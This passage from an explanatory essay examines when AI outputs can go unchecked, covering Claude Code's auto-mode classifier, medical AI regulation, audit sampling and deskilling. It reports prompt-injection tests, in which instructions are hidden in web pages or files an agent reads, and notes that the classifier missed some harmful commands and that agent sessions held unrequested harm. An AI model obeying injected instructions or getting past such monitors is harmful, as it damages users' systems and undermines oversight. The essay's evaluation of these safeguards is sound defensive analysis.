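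If a human check is ineffective, that is a reason to replace it, but not a reason to trust the agent. Trust has to be based on the agent's own record or on the classifier, which missed 11% of the commands. The testers also had less to lose because they worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects. Anthropic's data from real use are consistent with the study but harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

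Anthropic also commissioned tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. The testers ran each of 72 scenarios ten times on each Claude model in auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts per model succeeded. Repeated runs of a scenario are not independent, so the rule of three should be applied to the 72 scenarios, which gives an upper bound of about 4% on the success rate. The bound would be about 0.4% if all 720 attempts were independent.

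The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant approval requests do not make people safe. But he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results, and he doubts that any classifier could stop an agent from installing an innocent-looking package that steals data. He prefers to run agents without access to anything they could badly damage. This limits the harm from a failure without requiring anyone to watch for it.

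Explanations seem more useful for the decisions that users still make. Users approved 97% of requests for single actions but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented before starting work. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, so users can compare it with what they want. Some users may have rejected a plan because they had changed their minds, but the difference suggests that people read plans more carefully than requests for single actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

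### What American and European law ask of explanations

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must let professionals "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations. The FDA's guidance on this exemption, revised in January 2026, recommends telling professionals in plain language which data the software uses, how its logic works and how its developers tested it. Software for urgent decisions does not qualify, because the professional may not have time for that review.

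This rule lets the FDA check software less because explanations allow doctors to check it themselves. Software that meets the other conditions can reach doctors without the FDA assessing it first if they can review the basis for its recommendations. The weakness of this approach is that doctors may still miss errors in recommendations they can review, as Jabbour and colleagues' experiment with clinicians showed.

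The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, even if it explains its results well. IDx-DR is therefore a medical device, and the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR* places it in class II, the middle of three risk classes.

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, including many medical devices and systems that assess job or loan applicants. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output, override it and stop it.

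The Act thus also treats explanation as a means of checking, but in general it does not require anyone to approve every output. Oversight has to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces: two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Buijsman observes that the most visible way to meet the oversight requirement is to make the AI's output advisory and leave the final decision to a person. But this may not be enough because, as he also argues, people often use accurate advice badly.

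Neither law treats an explanation as a reason for users to check less. Under the AI Act, a hospital that wanted to drop checks would have to show that its oversight was still effective, and a trial or a regular audit would be better evidence of that than a heatmap.

The American exemption already applies. As passed in 2024, the EU's AI Act was due to apply its rules for most high-risk systems from August 2026, and for AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

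### Auditing a sample

*Trust in Clinical AI*, by Browne, Bakker and colleagues (2022), argues that keeping doctors' trust in line with a system's abilities takes more than explanations and has to continue after the system is in use. If no one checks the system, there is little information for adjusting that trust. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* points out that autonomous eye screening reaches more patients but loses the continual feedback that clinicians would otherwise supply.

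A hospital can recover some of that feedback by auditing a random sample of unchecked outputs. Suppose it has 20,000 scans a year and has stopped checking 16,000 of them, because tests showed an error rate of 4% on scans of that kind. It wants to notice if the rate doubles to 8%. It will accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants a 90% chance of an alarm when the rate has doubled. If *p*₀ is the old error rate and *p*₁ the new one, the number of scans it needs is approximately:

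*n* = [(1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 1.282 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

The numbers 1.645 and 1.282 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and 90% targets. The smaller the change the hospital wants to detect, the more scans it has to audit.

| Error rate the hospital wants to detect | Scans per audit |
|---|---|
| 10% | 139 |
| 8% | 281 |
| 6% | 982 |

In an audit of 281 scans, the hospital should expect about 11 errors if the error rate has not changed and about 22 if it has doubled. It would investigate if it found 17 or more. One such audit every three months would cover 7% of the unchecked scans.

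This schedule has drawbacks even when it works. With four audits a year, the hospital would have a false alarm about one year in five. If the error rate doubled just after an audit, the system would make about 160 extra errors on the 4,000 scans before the next audit. Auditing about 94 scans a month and combining the results from the latest three months would take the same effort and could reveal a large change sooner.

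The auditors also have to find the errors. They should read each scan before they see the system's answer, and a second expert should settle any disagreements. If the auditors miss half the errors, the hospital will underestimate the error rate however many scans they read.

Some failures are too rare for audits of this size to detect reliably. In MASAI's AI group, 1.55 women per 1,000 had an interval cancer. To detect a doubling of that rate with the same chances of error, a screening programme would need about 7,700 women and up to two years for all the cancers to appear, so it also needs warning signs that appear sooner.

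### Changed inputs and new versions

A hospital can often see that a system's inputs have changed before it learns whether the outputs have got worse. For example, Transpara gave 7.2% of mammograms in the trial a score of 10. A clinic that screens 2,000 women a month from a similar population should expect about 144 such scores, and the count would rarely fall below 109 or rise above 179 by chance. A count outside that range would be a reason to look for a cause, such as a new machine or older patients.

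This kind of alarm works immediately because it doesn't need correct diagnoses for comparison, but it doesn't measure accuracy. A change in the patients may alter the scores without making the system less accurate. The system could also start to miss one type of tumour without visibly changing the overall distribution of scores. A hospital can use input alarms to decide when to do an extra audit, but not to replace the regular ones.

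The share of photographs that IDx-DR rejects is an obvious thing to monitor. A clinic that expected 4% and got 26% would know within days that its patients, equipment or procedure differed from those in the trial.

A good explanation can help a clinic decide what to monitor. IDx-DR wrongly flagged younger patients more often than those over 65. Abràmoff and colleagues think this is probably because a membrane in younger people's eyes is highly reflective, and the software can misclassify the reflections as fatty deposits caused by diabetes. A clinic with this explanation can audit younger patients' results separately, and has reason to run an extra audit if it buys a camera with a brighter flash.

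Software updates can undermine earlier evidence even if the patients stay the same. When Digital Diagnostics, which makes IDx-DR, modified the algorithm for version 2.3, it tested the new version on an existing dataset, according to Innolitics. This is much quicker than a new trial and lets developers compare both versions on the same images. But testing on old photographs doesn't measure how well the new version works with new cameras or staff. If developers keep using the same images to choose between versions, they may also pick one that does better on those images than on others.

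An update can raise a system's overall accuracy and still introduce new errors. Suppose that on 1,000 stored scans, an update corrects 30 errors and introduces 10 new ones, raising accuracy from 94% to 96%. If all 10 new errors are on children's scans, which the physicians had stopped checking because the old version was so accurate on them, the update may leave children worse off. The hospital should therefore look at which answers changed, especially in cases that nobody checks any more.

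Coding agents change so often that test results soon go out of date. Anthropic's comparison with a competitor's agent used the versions available on July 17, 2026. By the time Anthropic published the comparison three weeks later, the competitor had released a new version of its automated reviewer, which Anthropic acknowledged might change the results.

### Restoring checks

Warnings are useful only if people know how to respond. In all three deployments, the designers decided in advance what would happen when the system could not perform its task.

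| | What triggers it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI | The software fails to score a mammogram | The mammogram gets standard double reading |
| IDx-DR | The photographs are not good enough | Staff retake them, with eye drops if necessary |
| Claude Code in auto mode | The classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session | The user has to approve actions again |

These rules respond to failures that the software can detect, such as the 342 mammograms it failed to analyse in MASAI. A hospital also needs rules for confident but wrong answers. If an audit finds 17 errors, the rule might be to check all new scans of that kind from the next morning and to review the recent ones that nobody checked. The hospital should also decide beforehand what would let it stop these extra checks, such as finding the cause and passing a new test. Otherwise managers may be tempted to dismiss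 the audit's findings, because checking costs money and slows the department down.

Restoring checks also takes people. In MASAI, the AI group needed about 48,000 fewer readings than the other group. A screening programme that used this saving to employ fewer radiologists could not bring back double reading quickly. It could prepare by giving the remaining radiologists other work that can be postponed, or by arranging help from another region.

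### Losing the skill to check

People who no longer do a task may also get worse at it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy. The best-known evidence of harm to doctors' skills also comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer.

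The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months afterwards, when they used AI for some colonoscopies but not others. The drop of six percentage points was statistically significant. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

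The study was not a randomised trial, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. The patients who had colonoscopies without AI in the second period may have been less likely to have adenomas. The doctors were also busier, since the centres did nearly 1,400 colonoscopies in that period, with and without AI. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, and they may instead have got used to waiting for the software to point things out. That habit would be easier to reverse, but just as harmful when the software was not working.

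MASAI cannot show whether radiologists lose skill in the same way. The trial's radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read, so they worked without AI in about half of their sessions. If a clinic uses the system for every mammogram, its radiologists will no longer get that practice.

Lack of practice may also affect the people who operate a system. In Hunfeld and colleagues' study, IDx-DR rejected 46.9% of the photographs that a medical student took on the first day and none on the fourth. After the student had a break of more than six months, it rejected 18.8%. These figures come from one person and few patients, but they suggest that a clinic should watch its rejection rate whenever staff return from a long absence.

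A hospital can protect skills by having physicians do some of their work without AI and recording how well they do. The audits could also serve this purpose if physicians take turns reading the sampled scans before they see the system's answers. Some professionals keep practising without being told to. BoneXpert is designed to automate the estimation of a child's bone age from an X-ray, but in a survey cited by Browne and colleagues, 82% of radiologists who use it still assess the images to some extent. They save less time than they could, but they stay able to notice when the software goes wrong.

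### Whether an audited system is still a trusted one

A hospital can trust its system and still audit it regularly, although Baier wrote that trusting means using fewer audits. Audits replace checks in which a physician rereads each scan and can correct the diagnosis before anyone acts on it. An audit of 7% of the scans mainly helps the hospital decide whether to keep relying on the system next month. For the other 93%, the hospital acts on the system's answer without finding out whether it is right.

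The hospital therefore trusts the individual outputs a good deal while monitoring the system that produces them. If trust is a quantity, as Ferrario holds, the audits lower the hospital's trust somewhat, but far less than checking every scan would. The earlier, stricter idea of simple trust rules out any plan to gather further information, so in this sense the hospital does not trust the system, however few scans it audits.

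The physicians on the ward can meet the stricter definition because they use the answers and leave the audits to others. But they may be trusting the auditors as well as the AI system. If the hospital abolished the audits to save money, a physician who carried on as before would be trusting the system itself, while one who went back to rereading scans would have been trusting the system and its auditors together. The second physician would be right to resume checking if her original evidence came from a trial of an older version of the system.
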